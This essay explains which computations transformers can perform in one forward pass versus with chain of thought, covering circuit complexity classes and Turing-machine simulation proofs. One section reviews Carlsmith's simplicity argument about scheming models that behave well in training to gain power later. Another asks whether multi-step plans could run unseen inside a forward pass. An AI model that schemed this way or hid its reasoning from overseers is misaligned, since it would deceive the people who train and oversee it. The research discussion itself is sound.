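# What chain of thought lets transformers compute, and how many bits of weights a serial algorithm needs

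## Transformers, serial computation and the counting of bits

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and produces the next small piece of it. Essentially all of today's large language models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, are transformers. Computer scientists also study the transformer as a model of computation, as they do circuits and idealised computers, asking which problems it can solve with a given number of layers, numerical accuracy and amount of text written before the answer. A transformer that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work, but one that first writes out intermediate results and reads them back can in principle carry out any algorithm. It is less settled how much of the network the algorithm takes up.

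### Inside a transformer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of d numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through L layers in sequence, and each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, sets out the standard formal version, in which a layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

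Attention moves information between positions. At each position i, the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Position i receives the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. A layer usually runs several copies of this process, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

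The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies and adds once more. Both parts add their output to the vector already there.

Many theorems replace softmax with something easier to analyse. In hard attention, only the highest-scoring position counts, and the average-hard variant splits the weight equally among positions that tie for the top score. Deployed models use softmax, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax attention can imitate most of the hard variants. The theorems also specify the precision, which is the number of bits the network uses for each number. Precision is commonly allowed to grow with the logarithm of the input length n, which gives enough bits to write down a position in the text.

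After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. This run, from the tokens so far to one new token, is a forward pass. If the rule always picks the most probable token, the model is a fixed function from strings to tokens, called a next-token generator.

The weights, or parameters, are all the numbers the network learns. Training sets them, and they don't change afterwards. The same weights process inputs of any length up to a limit the developer sets. The number of layers, L, is also fixed, for hard questions as well as easy ones, and each layer handles all positions at the same time. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no consecutive stages, and much of the theory depends on this.

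### Feeding the output back in

After producing a token, a model can append it to the input and run again. If F is the next-token generator and w is the original input, the first pass yields F(w) and the second runs on w followed by F(w). Each later pass also runs on the original input followed by all the tokens produced so far. The tokens a model writes this way before giving its answer are its chain of thought, or CoT. Most modern language models work like this.

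Chain of thought lets a transformer run more consecutive stages of computation than it has layers. The token that comes out of the top layer in one pass enters the bottom layer in the next, so a 50-layer model that writes a thousand tokens can run a computation through as many as 50,000 layers in sequence, reusing the same weights on every pass. Only one token is fed back per pass, so an algorithm has to be divided into steps that fit through that bottleneck.

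A model's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights. A theorem about expressivity shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### Why some work has to wait

Suppose there are 1,024 numbers to add. One person needs 1,023 additions, one after another. A large team can add all 512 pairs at once, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. The team still does 1,023 additions, but in ten steps instead of 1,023. This works because the total is the same however the numbers are grouped.

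Repeated squaring modulo a prime p means squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by p, and then doing the same to the result. Starting from 5 with p = 23, this gives 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12 and so on. Postponing the division until the end doesn't help, because the number of digits roughly doubles with every squaring, and after a thousand squarings no computer could store the result. This computation is serial, which means that each step needs the result of the one before it, so extra processors cannot remove the wait.

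If the modulus is a prime p, there is a partial shortcut. T squarings raise the starting number to the power 2ᵀ, and by Fermat's little theorem this exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by p − 1. For p = 23 and a thousand squarings, the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ shrinks to 12, and a handful of multiplications show that 5¹² leaves the remainder 18. For a large prime, the shortcut reduces a very long run to roughly as many steps as p has binary digits, and nobody knows how to shorten it much further. Cryptographers who want a delay that nobody can skip therefore use the product of two large secret primes as the modulus, so that the shortcut requires knowing the factors. The belief that the squarings must then be done one by one is well tested, but nobody has proved it.

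### Circuits and the classes they define

Complexity theory uses Boolean circuits to make unavoidable waiting precise. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit, such as their AND or OR. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the output takes when every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready.

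A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n. A family is uniform if one short procedure can produce the circuit for any n. In a non-uniform family, each length can have its own unrelated design, so the family as a whole can contain unlimited information. In all the classes below, circuit size is at most polynomial in n.

| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
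|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; at most two inputs per gate | Evaluating a logical formula such as "(a AND b) OR NOT c", given the values of its variables |
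| P | Any algorithm whose number of steps is at most polynomial in n; no limit on depth | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit, given its description and its input |

Each class contains the ones above it. Two-input gates can compute majority in logarithmic depth, for instance, so TC0 is inside NC1. The formula and the circuit in the last two rows differ in how often they can use an intermediate result. A formula uses each one once, so an algorithm can break it into balanced halves and work on them in parallel. A circuit may reuse its intermediate results many times and may be nearly as deep as it is large, and no one knows a general way to make it shallow. Circuit evaluation is also complete for P, which means a simple translation turns any other problem in P into an instance of it. If TC0 circuits could evaluate arbitrary circuits, TC0 and P would be the same class, and every polynomial-time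 algorithm would have a constant-depth equivalent.

These classes matter here because a transformer's forward pass is a shallow, wide computation, and it is in TC0 under common assumptions about numerical precision.

AC0 is known to be strictly smaller than TC0. TC0 circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and in the 1980s Ajtai, and independently Furst, Saxe and Sipser, proved that AC0 circuits cannot. The separations higher up the ladder are mostly believed, not proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled it, since NC1 lies inside P.

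A major result from November 2026 does not change this. Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. It shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow ranked the proof as the year's most important result in the field so far, but judged that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a limit on them need not apply to Boolean circuits. Statements that a forward pass "cannot" solve some problem in NC1 or P therefore often assume that the classes really are different.

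### One table of rules for every length

The same Turing machine works for inputs of every length. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol; a head that reads and writes one cell at a time; and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a table that gives, for each pair of current state and symbol read, the symbol to write, which way to move the head, and the next state.

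Three entries are enough to add one to a binary number. The head starts at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". On a 1, the machine writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". On a 0 or a blank cell, it writes 1 and halts. This turns 1011 into 1100, and the same three entries work on a number with a million digits.

The size of such a table is the number of entries times the bits per entry. In the example, each entry specifies one of two next states (carry or halt), one of three symbols and one of two directions. That makes 12 possibilities, which fit into 4 bits, so the three entries take 12 bits. A machine with 20 states and 4 symbols has 80 entries. Each specifies one of 21 × 4 × 2 = 168 possibilities, which takes 8 bits, so the table takes 640 bits. The table is the same size whether the machine halts after ten steps or ten trillion, so a short program can produce a very long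 computation.

A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. The universal machine's table never changes, and the program is part of the input.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to specify it under some stated code. Kolmogorov complexity uses the most powerful kind of code, programs for a fixed universal machine U. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes U print that string and halt. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits. Running time does not affect the measure. In the instruction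 "Square this number T times", specifying T takes about 10 bits when T is a thousand and 20 bits when T is a million, although the work has grown a thousandfold.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a suitable translator in front of the program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of the translator. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for short programs it can be much larger than the program itself.

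### The simplicity argument about scheming

These measures have also been used in a debate about scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power or freedom later. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument that simplicity makes schemers more likely. Training may favour networks that implement simpler algorithms, perhaps because these leave more parameters free for other uses. A wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas far fewer would produce good behaviour in training without scheming. The simplest goal that leads to scheming could therefore be simpler than any goal that produces good behaviour without it.

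Carlsmith thought that schemers could probably have simpler goals, but that this might save very few parameters. A model that understands the world already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so a simpler goal saves only on the extra parameters that specify which concept is the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a label for each takes 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter and the simplest non-scheming goal has a label of about average length, choosing the simplest possible goal instead saves at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

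This estimate borrows an assumption from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose toy model adds up the complexity of a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal, and lets only the goal vary. Carlsmith also doubted that only the goal varies. A schemer has to work out that reward is useful to it and when to defect, while a model with no hidden agenda does not. That reasoning might add parameters to the algorithm itself, on top of any extra running time. Even a modest addition of this kind would outweigh a saving of some 50 parameters.

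How complex an algorithm is depends on what one counts. Hubinger measures the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so the result depends on the language chosen. Carlsmith was unsure when the constants introduced by that choice matter, but they plainly could in a comparison involving about 50 bits. Carlsmith often preferred to ask how many parameters the network itself uses for the algorithm. A related quantity, weight complexity, is the description length of the weights that make a model carry out a given computation.

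A model that reasons within one forward pass has to fit successive steps into successive layers, and may need separate weights for each. A model that writes out a chain of thought can apply the same weights at every step, much as a Turing machine applies the same table, so longer deliberation might take more tokens but hardly any more weights. If so, the schemer's extra strategic reasoning would make it only slightly less simple. This conclusion requires that a transformer can hold a serial algorithm in about as few bits as the algorithm's own program takes, and that a short program can describe strategic reasoning.

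## What a single forward pass cannot compute

Because a transformer has the same number of layers for every input, theorists can set upper bounds on what it computes in one forward pass. An upper bound here is a class of problems that contains everything such a network could compute under any setting of its weights. The class depends on the precision of the network's numbers. If each number has about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, this class is TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). If each number has a constant number of bits, like the 16 or 32 on real hardware, the class is AC0, which is weaker because it lacks majority gates, as Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Both bounds hold even if the network's vectors get longer with the input, as long as their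 length stays polynomial in n.

### Turning layers into circuits

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, joins these into a circuit for the whole layer, and stacks L of these layer circuits to simulate an L-layer network.

With logarithmic precision, the query, key and value at one position in one layer come from multiplying and adding numbers, which TC0 circuits can do. A circuit can compute the exponential in softmax with a lookup table. A number with 3 log₂ n bits, for example, has only n³ possible values, so the circuit can store the rounded exponential of each one and still have polynomially many gates. Attention also averages over positions, which means adding up to n numbers at once, and the circuit needs majority gates for this. With some of its inputs fixed to 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least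 k of the others are 1. A row of such gates, one for each k, counts the 1s in a single stage, and constant-depth circuits for adding n numbers rely on counts like these.

The full circuit has a parallel copy of this circuitry for every position, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If one layer needs a circuit of depth 20, a 50-layer transformer needs one of depth 1,000, regardless of input length.

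The 2023 proof assumed that the network computes each long sum exactly and rounds once at the end, but actual computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the terms. Li and colleagues showed that the TC0 bound still holds with this rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the question open for floating-point numbers, which use some of their bits for an exponent. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2025) proved that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even when each number has polynomially many bits.

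### Why constant precision rules out parity

No family of AC0 circuits can compute parity, so a transformer with constant precision must get parity wrong on some inputs once they are long enough. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption.

The limit comes from rounding. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000, so the count stops increasing. The proof by Li and colleagues generalizes this. When a network adds a long list of numbers and rounds at every step, the running total can take only a fixed number of values, so the addition acts as a finite automaton with those values as its states. Rounded addition also preserves order, meaning that if the same number is added to two running totals, the larger one cannot end up smaller. An automaton with this property cannot cycle between states when it reads the same number repeatedly.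 Parity requires such a cycle, because every new 1 has to swap "even" and "odd". Classical results on automata then give an AC0 circuit for any automaton without these cycles.

The two bounds are also close to exact. Li and colleagues showed that if the dimension of the vectors can grow polynomially with input length, constant-precision transformers can compute everything in AC0 and logarithmic-precision ones everything in TC0, though possibly with different weights for each input length. Such a logarithmic-precision transformer can therefore compute parity, and any problem it can't compute must lie outside TC0.

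### Composing permutations of five objects

Circuits that can count can do most ordinary arithmetic. The standard example of a problem they seem unable to solve is one where the order of the items matters, so counting them isn't enough.

A permutation of five objects is a rearrangement, which one can write as a list. Take three of them:

- a = 2 3 4 5 1
- b = 2 1 3 4 5
- c = 1 2 5 3 4

We compose a with b by reading b from left to right and replacing each number with the entry at that position in a. The first number in b is 2, and the second entry of a is 3, so the result begins with 3. The next number in b is 1, and the first entry of a is 2, so 2 comes next. The full result is 3 2 4 5 1. Composing that with c in the same way gives 3 2 1 4 5.

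Starting from the other end gives the same result. Composing b with c gives 2 1 5 3 4, and composing a with that gives 3 2 1 4 5 again. But swapping a and b changes their composition, since b composed with a is 1 3 4 5 2.

The problem is to decide whether a list of n permutations of five objects composes to 1 2 3 4 5, the permutation that changes nothing. This is easy to do one permutation at a time, because there are only 120 possible results and seven bits are enough to store the current one. Grouping doesn't change the result, so neighbouring pairs can also be composed in parallel, then pairs of those results, finishing in about log₂ n rounds. This puts the problem in NC1. Nobody knows whether constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve it.

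A transformer with constant precision cannot compose a list of permutations of five objects in a single forward pass, because it cannot compute parity, which is a special case. A string of bits becomes such a list if every 1 is replaced with 2 1 3 4 5, which swaps two objects, and every 0 with 1 2 3 4 5, which changes nothing. The list composes to 1 2 3 4 5 exactly when the number of 1s is even.

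### Barrington's theorem

Logarithmic precision requires a stronger argument, which uses David Barrington's 1986 theorem that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. This means that an AC0 reduction can turn any instance of a problem in NC1 into a list of permutations to compose.

The translation turns a logical formula and the values of its variables into a list of permutations. The list composes to the identity (the permutation that changes nothing) if the formula is false, and to a chosen permutation s if it is true. The permutation s moves all five objects in a single cycle. A single variable becomes a list with one entry, which is s if the variable is 1 and the identity if it is 0.

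To compute A AND B, start with a list for A that composes to s when A is true and to the identity when A is false, and a similar list for B that gives t. The list for A AND B joins four lists in order: the one for A, the one for B, a version for A that gives the inverse of s, and a version for B that gives the inverse of t. If A is false, both of its lists compose to the identity, leaving t and its inverse, which cancel. The same happens if B is false. If both are true, the result is s, t, inverse s, inverse t, which would cancel if these were numbers being multiplied, but the order of permutations matters. With s = 2 3 4 5 1 and t = 3 1 5 2 4, the result is 4 1 5 3 2, which is again a single cycle through all five objects, so it can be used in the next AND.

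NOT adds at most one permutation to the list, and OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of the formula makes the list about four times as long. A formula for an NC1 problem has a number of levels proportional to log n, so the list's length, about four to that power, is polynomial in n. The construction needs at least five objects. With four or fewer, combinations of this kind always give the identity after a few levels of nesting, and TC0 circuits can compose the list.

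A TC0 circuit that could compose permutations of five objects could therefore solve every problem in NC1 by first translating it into a sequence of permutations, and the two classes would be the same. Li and colleagues' result for transformers is therefore conditional. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compose these permutations in one pass for sequences of every length, though one that writes down its running result can.

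### The unproved assumption

TC0 and NC1 are believed to differ, but this still seems to be unproven. AI systems have settled many old questions in complexity theory this year, and this could easily have been one of them.

Recent proofs in complexity theory do not appear to have settled whether TC0 and NC1 are the same. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) noted that none of them brings a resolution of P versus NP any closer. Lance Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity that the Boolean counterpart of November's proof that VP ≠ VNP would concern counting problems and circuits of depth about (log n)². The proof does not establish that counterpart, which would still leave open whether TC0 equals NC1. A day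 later, Scott Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) described further results, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, but listed none about TC0. The post is much more optimistic than Fortnow's about a proof that P differs from NP. Reports on the preprint server ECCC (2026) up to 21 November include a proof that two memory-based classes, NL and UL, are equal, but no separation of TC0 from NC1.

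The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are numerically close to what would separate TC0 from NC1. The best ones show that some NC1 problems need at least n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires at depth d, with c about 2.41, which is barely more than n when d is large. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that the same kind of bound for certain NC1-complete problems, with c close enough to 1, would separate the two classes. As of August 2026, nobody had improved on 2.41. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that arguments of the general type used against AC0 cannot prove strong limits on TC0 if certain standard cryptography is secure.

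### A limit that needs no assumption

*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves an unconditional result by analyzing the transformer directly instead of using circuit classes. The task is to compose functions in sequence. The prompt contains several functions, written as tables, and a starting value. The model has to look up the value in one table, look up the result in the next, and so on through the last table.

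For any fixed L, a decoder with L layers provably needs a width of at least n raised to some positive power to compose L functions. Today's language models are decoders, meaning that no position can use information from later positions. Width here means the number of attention heads, times the length of the vectors, times the bits per number. With one more layer, an exponentially narrower network is enough. Writing out a chain of thought has a similar effect.

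In the proof, each position holds part of the input and, in every layer, receives messages from earlier positions. The model's width limits how much information these messages can carry. If an early position holds a table, it has no information about which entries will matter later, and it can't send the whole table. Working layer by layer, Chen, Peng and Wu find large sets of inputs that have different answers but that the later positions still cannot tell apart.

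If the precision and the number of heads stay small, the vectors must get longer as the input does, and the weight matrices must grow with them. No single set of weights can then do the task in one pass at every length. But the bound may require very little growth, because the exponent of n shrinks exponentially as the number of layers, L, increases. With an exponent of 1/20, a prompt of a million tokens would require a width of about 2, which any practical network exceeds. The theorem therefore shows that width must eventually grow, but it doesn't give a useful figure for a model with dozens of layers.

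The result also depends on each position being unable to attend to later ones. An encoder, where every position can attend to the whole input, solves the task with exponentially fewer layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that lower bounds for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough. This partly explains why the unconditional result covers only decoders.

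### Letting the depth grow

All of these limits assume a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to log n can solve two problems that, under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers cannot.

One problem is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check in a single reading from left to right. Composing permutations of five objects is an example, and it needs 120 memory states. The model combines neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and each round takes a constant number of layers. The other problem is graph connectivity: whether a path leads from one given point in a network to another. Each round doubles the path length the model can check. Once it has found which points lie within four steps of each other, it can find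 those within eight by looking for a point within four steps of both. The construction needs blank padding tokens as working space for these checks, about one for each triple of points. In both cases the extra depth comes from running the same block of layers again, so it adds no weights.

Logarithmically many tokens are much less useful than logarithmically many layers. Li and colleagues showed that a model that writes only about log n tokens before its answer is still in TC0, or in AC0 if its precision is constant. With two possible tokens and log₂ n steps, there are only n possible chains of thought. A circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point, and take the answer from the chain that passes. Layers carry far more information from one stage to the next, because each layer passes on a vector at every position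 while each written token passes on a single symbol.

Logarithmic depth helps with problems that can be solved quickly in parallel. A transformer with log n layers can be simulated by a threshold circuit of logarithmic depth, by the earlier stacking argument. No one knows how to solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, in that depth.

### Finite models and finite inputs

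These theorems assume fixed depth and unlimited input length n, so they don't rule out any particular task for a real model, which might have a hundred layers and a context window of 256,000 tokens. At a single input length, a constant-depth circuit can compute any function, if only by storing a table of the answers.

The table is impractical because there are about 6 × 10²⁰ lists of just ten permutations. But the existing lower bounds don't rule out a practical circuit. In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved that a circuit of depth k without majority gates needs roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(k−1)) gates to compute the parity of n bits. A hundred-layer transformer might correspond to a circuit of depth 300. For an input of a million bits, the formula then gives a lower bound of about two gates.

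An asymptotic bound describes how the required network size grows with the input. If TC0 differs from NC1, as is usually assumed, then at any fixed depth no polynomial in n bounds the size of the network needed to compose n permutations, so widening the model eventually becomes impractical. Adding layers works much better. If each round of combining neighbouring pairs took eight layers, 96 layers would allow twelve rounds, enough to compose 4,096 permutations, and eight more layers would double that number. A deep model could therefore have enough layers for any list it is likely to be given, even if the problem lies outside TC0.

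For computations with no known shortcut, however, the number of layers is a practical limit even at ordinary lengths. One example is repeated squaring modulo the product of two large secret primes. A network with a hundred layers that did a whole squaring in each one could do only a hundred squarings, and a thousand would take ten times the depth.

A single wrong answer is enough to satisfy the bounds. But if composing permutations is hard for constant-depth circuits, they must also fail on a sizeable share of random lists, at least when the task is to give the whole composition and not just to say whether it is the identity. Any list can be scrambled by inserting a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, absorbing them into the entries on either side, and composing the last entry with one more random permutation. The new list is completely random, and undoing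 the extra permutation turns its composition back into that of the original list. A constant-depth circuit that gave the right composition for 90 per cent of random lists could therefore be used to compose any list, by scrambling it in several ways and taking a majority vote.

The theorems therefore don't rule out all strategic reasoning in a single forward pass. A large model might work through a plan with a few dozen dependent steps in its layers without writing any visible text, though not one with thousands of steps and no shortcut. But each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the model has to store a procedure twelve times to use it in twelve successive rounds.

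## How written steps let a transformer run a Turing machine

A transformer that writes out its intermediate results needs only one copy of a procedure, because the same weights produce every new token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such a transformer can run any Turing machine by writing one token per machine step, plus one for each symbol of the answer. The number of steps may be any polynomial in the input length. The layers and weights depend on the machine but not on the input length, although the numbers inside the network need more bits as the run gets longer.

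Jorge Pérez and colleagues had shown in 2019 that transformers can simulate Turing machines. Their model used separate networks for reading the input and writing the output, and its position vectors contained numbers that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needs neither and applies to decoder-only transformers.

### What a given number of tokens can do

Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, where t may depend on the input length n. SPACE(s) is the same for the number of tape cells used, not counting the input, and CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that each of these classes contains the one before it:

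TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left half comes from simulating a Turing machine with a transformer, and the right half from simulating the transformer on a machine with little memory. That machine stores the tokens written so far, which takes about t cells. A forward pass is in TC0, so the machine can evaluate it with about log n cells of working memory, which it reuses for each token. To save time instead of memory, a machine can carry out the transformer's arithmetic directly. Each of the n + t positions attends to up to n + t others, so this takes about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

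The memory bound implies that a transformer writing about log n tokens can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether such short chains could solve the hardest problems in L. Li and colleagues' argument, in which a circuit checks every possible short chain in parallel, implies that they cannot unless TC0 and L are the same class.

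By writing about n tokens on an input of length n, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed amount of memory. It can therefore compose a sequence of permutations of five objects, which it probably can't do in a single pass. But any problem it solves with about n tokens must also be solvable with memory proportional to n.

With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Every problem in P has a Turing machine that takes polynomially many steps, so polynomially many tokens are enough. Conversely, an ordinary algorithm can simulate the whole chain in roughly (n + t)² time, which is polynomial whenever t is. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

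Merrill and Sabharwal thought that improving the memory bound by much would require a major advance in complexity theory, because it would also show how to run every Turing machine in less memory. Ryan Williams made that advance in 2025 by proving that about √(t log t) cells are enough to simulate any t-step machine. A much tighter memory bound for chains of thought may therefore be possible.

### A tape made of tokens

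A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a language model cannot erase a token it has written. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token therefore records only what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The model never writes out the tape itself, so at each step it has to work out the symbol under the head from this list of changes.

The latest token gives the current state. The head's position is its starting cell plus the sum of its moves so far, with a right move counted as +1 and a left move as −1. Attention can collect these moves from the earlier tokens. The model then finds the last time the head was on this cell and takes the symbol written there. If the head has never been there, the cell still holds its original content, either an input symbol or a blank.

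The state and the symbol together determine the next step, which a feed-forward layer looks up. The layer can do this with just one entry of its intermediate vector per rule. The entry for "state *carry*, symbol 1" adds 1 if the state is *carry* and 1 if the symbol is 1, then subtracts 1. The result is 1 if both match, and 0 or −1 otherwise. The layer sets negative numbers to zero, so the entry is positive only when both match. The weights that lead out of this entry then raise the score of the token for the correct next step.

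This lookup and the vocabulary of step tokens therefore encode the program. The attention that finds the head and the symbol depends only on how many tapes the Turing machine has.

### Adding one to 011

The three-entry machine for adding one to a binary number started at the rightmost digit. If the head starts at the leftmost digit instead, the machine needs one state to move the head to the right end and another to move it back. Each entry below gives the next state, the symbol to write and the move.

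| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *scan* | *scan*, 0, right | *scan*, 1, right | *carry*, blank, left |
| *carry* | *return*, 1, left | *carry*, 0, left | *return*, 1, left |
| *return* | *return*, 0, left | *return*, 1, left | *halt*, blank, right |

Each entry specifies one of four next states, one of three symbols and one of two moves. That makes 24 possibilities, so each entry takes 5 bits and the nine entries take 45 bits.

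Suppose the input is 011, which is 3 in binary, in cells 1 to 3. Merrill and Sabharwal use separate tapes for the input, the working and the output, but a single tape makes the example shorter. The model writes these tokens:

| Token | Head on cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | – | *scan*, no symbol, no move |
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | Input | *scan*, 0, right |
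| Step 2 | 2 | 1 | Input | *scan*, 1, right |
| Step 3 | 3 | 1 | Input | *scan*, 1, right |
| Step 4 | 4 | blank | Never visited | *carry*, blank, left |
| Step 5 | 3 | 1 | Step 3 | *carry*, 0, left |
| Step 6 | 2 | 1 | Step 2 | *carry*, 0, left |
| Step 7 | 1 | 0 | Step 1 | *return*, 1, left |
| Step 8 | 0 | blank | Never visited | *halt*, blank, right |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | Step 7 | 1 |
| Answer | 2 | 0 | Step 6 | 0 |
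| Answer | 3 | 0 | Step 5 | 0 |
| End | 4 | blank | Step 4 | end marker |

The answer is 100, which is binary for 4. After a *halt* token appears, the model moves the head one cell to the right for each token of the answer and copies the symbol there, stopping at the first blank. A number with a million digits would take about two million step tokens, all produced by the same nine rules.

### The layer-norm hash

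The hard part is finding the last visit to a cell. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so a position that gives equal weight to all the tokens before it gets the sum of the moves divided by the number of those tokens. In the example, the head is on cell 3 when the model chooses step 3 and again when it chooses step 5. The latest token has six tokens before it the first time and eight the second, including a marker at the beginning of the text. The network represents the same cell first as 3/6 and later as 3/8, so a simple comparison would not match them.

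Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. The network can also compute 1/6 and 1/8, by averaging a value that is 1 at the opening marker and 0 everywhere else. It then normalises the vector (x, y, −x, −y), where x is the position fraction and y is the reciprocal. The negative copies make the entries average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. The vector is (3/6, 1/6, −3/6, −1/6) at step 3 and (3/8, 1/8, −3/8, −1/8) at step 5. Both point in the same direction, so rescaling them to length 1 turns both into (3, 1, −3, −1) divided by √20.

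Each cell now has the same code at every point in the run. The dot product of the codes for cells q and k is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 if q and k are the same cell and is smaller otherwise. Cell 3 scores 1 with itself, about 0.990 with cell 2 and about 0.997 with cell 4. The proof uses hard attention, which selects the highest score however small the margin.

If the head has visited a cell several times, those visits all get the same score. To select the latest visit, the network subtracts a small penalty that shrinks for later positions, roughly 0.06/j⁴ at position j. It computes the penalty from the differences between 1/j, 1/(j−1), 1/(j−2) and 1/(j−3). The penalty is too small to make a wrong cell outscore the right one.

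Attention always returns a symbol, even for a cell that the head has never visited. The network therefore also retrieves the code of the cell that the symbol came from, and treats the current cell as unvisited if its code is different.

The margin between neighbouring cells i and i − 1 is about 1/(2i⁴), so the network needs about 4 log₂ i bits to tell them apart. This is why the theorem assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, fails by cell 70, whose score against cell 69 rounds to 1.

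### Closer to real transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem makes three more assumptions about the network. The network uses averaging hard attention instead of softmax. Its causal mask is strict, so a position cannot attend to itself. Otherwise, a search for the last visit to the current cell could find the current position. The network also applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector, as the hash requires, while standard transformers normalise the whole vector.

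Of these, hard attention is the biggest departure from deployed models. Softmax gives some weight to every position, so a tiny margin between scores hardly favours the right one. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for a tape cell by simulating a counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. Softmax attention can represent a counter well because the counter's value is the number of tokens that raised it minus the number that lowered it.

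To test whether a text contains an even number of a's, for example, the model keeps writing a "subtract 2" token while the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens is positive. With six a's, it writes three tokens, reaches zero and accepts. With five, it reaches −1, where no rule applies, and rejects.

Counting ignores order, so this method alone cannot check whether a text is a palindrome. Jiang and colleagues solve this with padding and a fixed positional encoding that is the same for every machine. The model first writes dummy tokens until the total length, in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. This takes more than two trillion tokens for a 40-letter input. The weights stay fixed, but the chain can be exponentially longer than the run it simulates.

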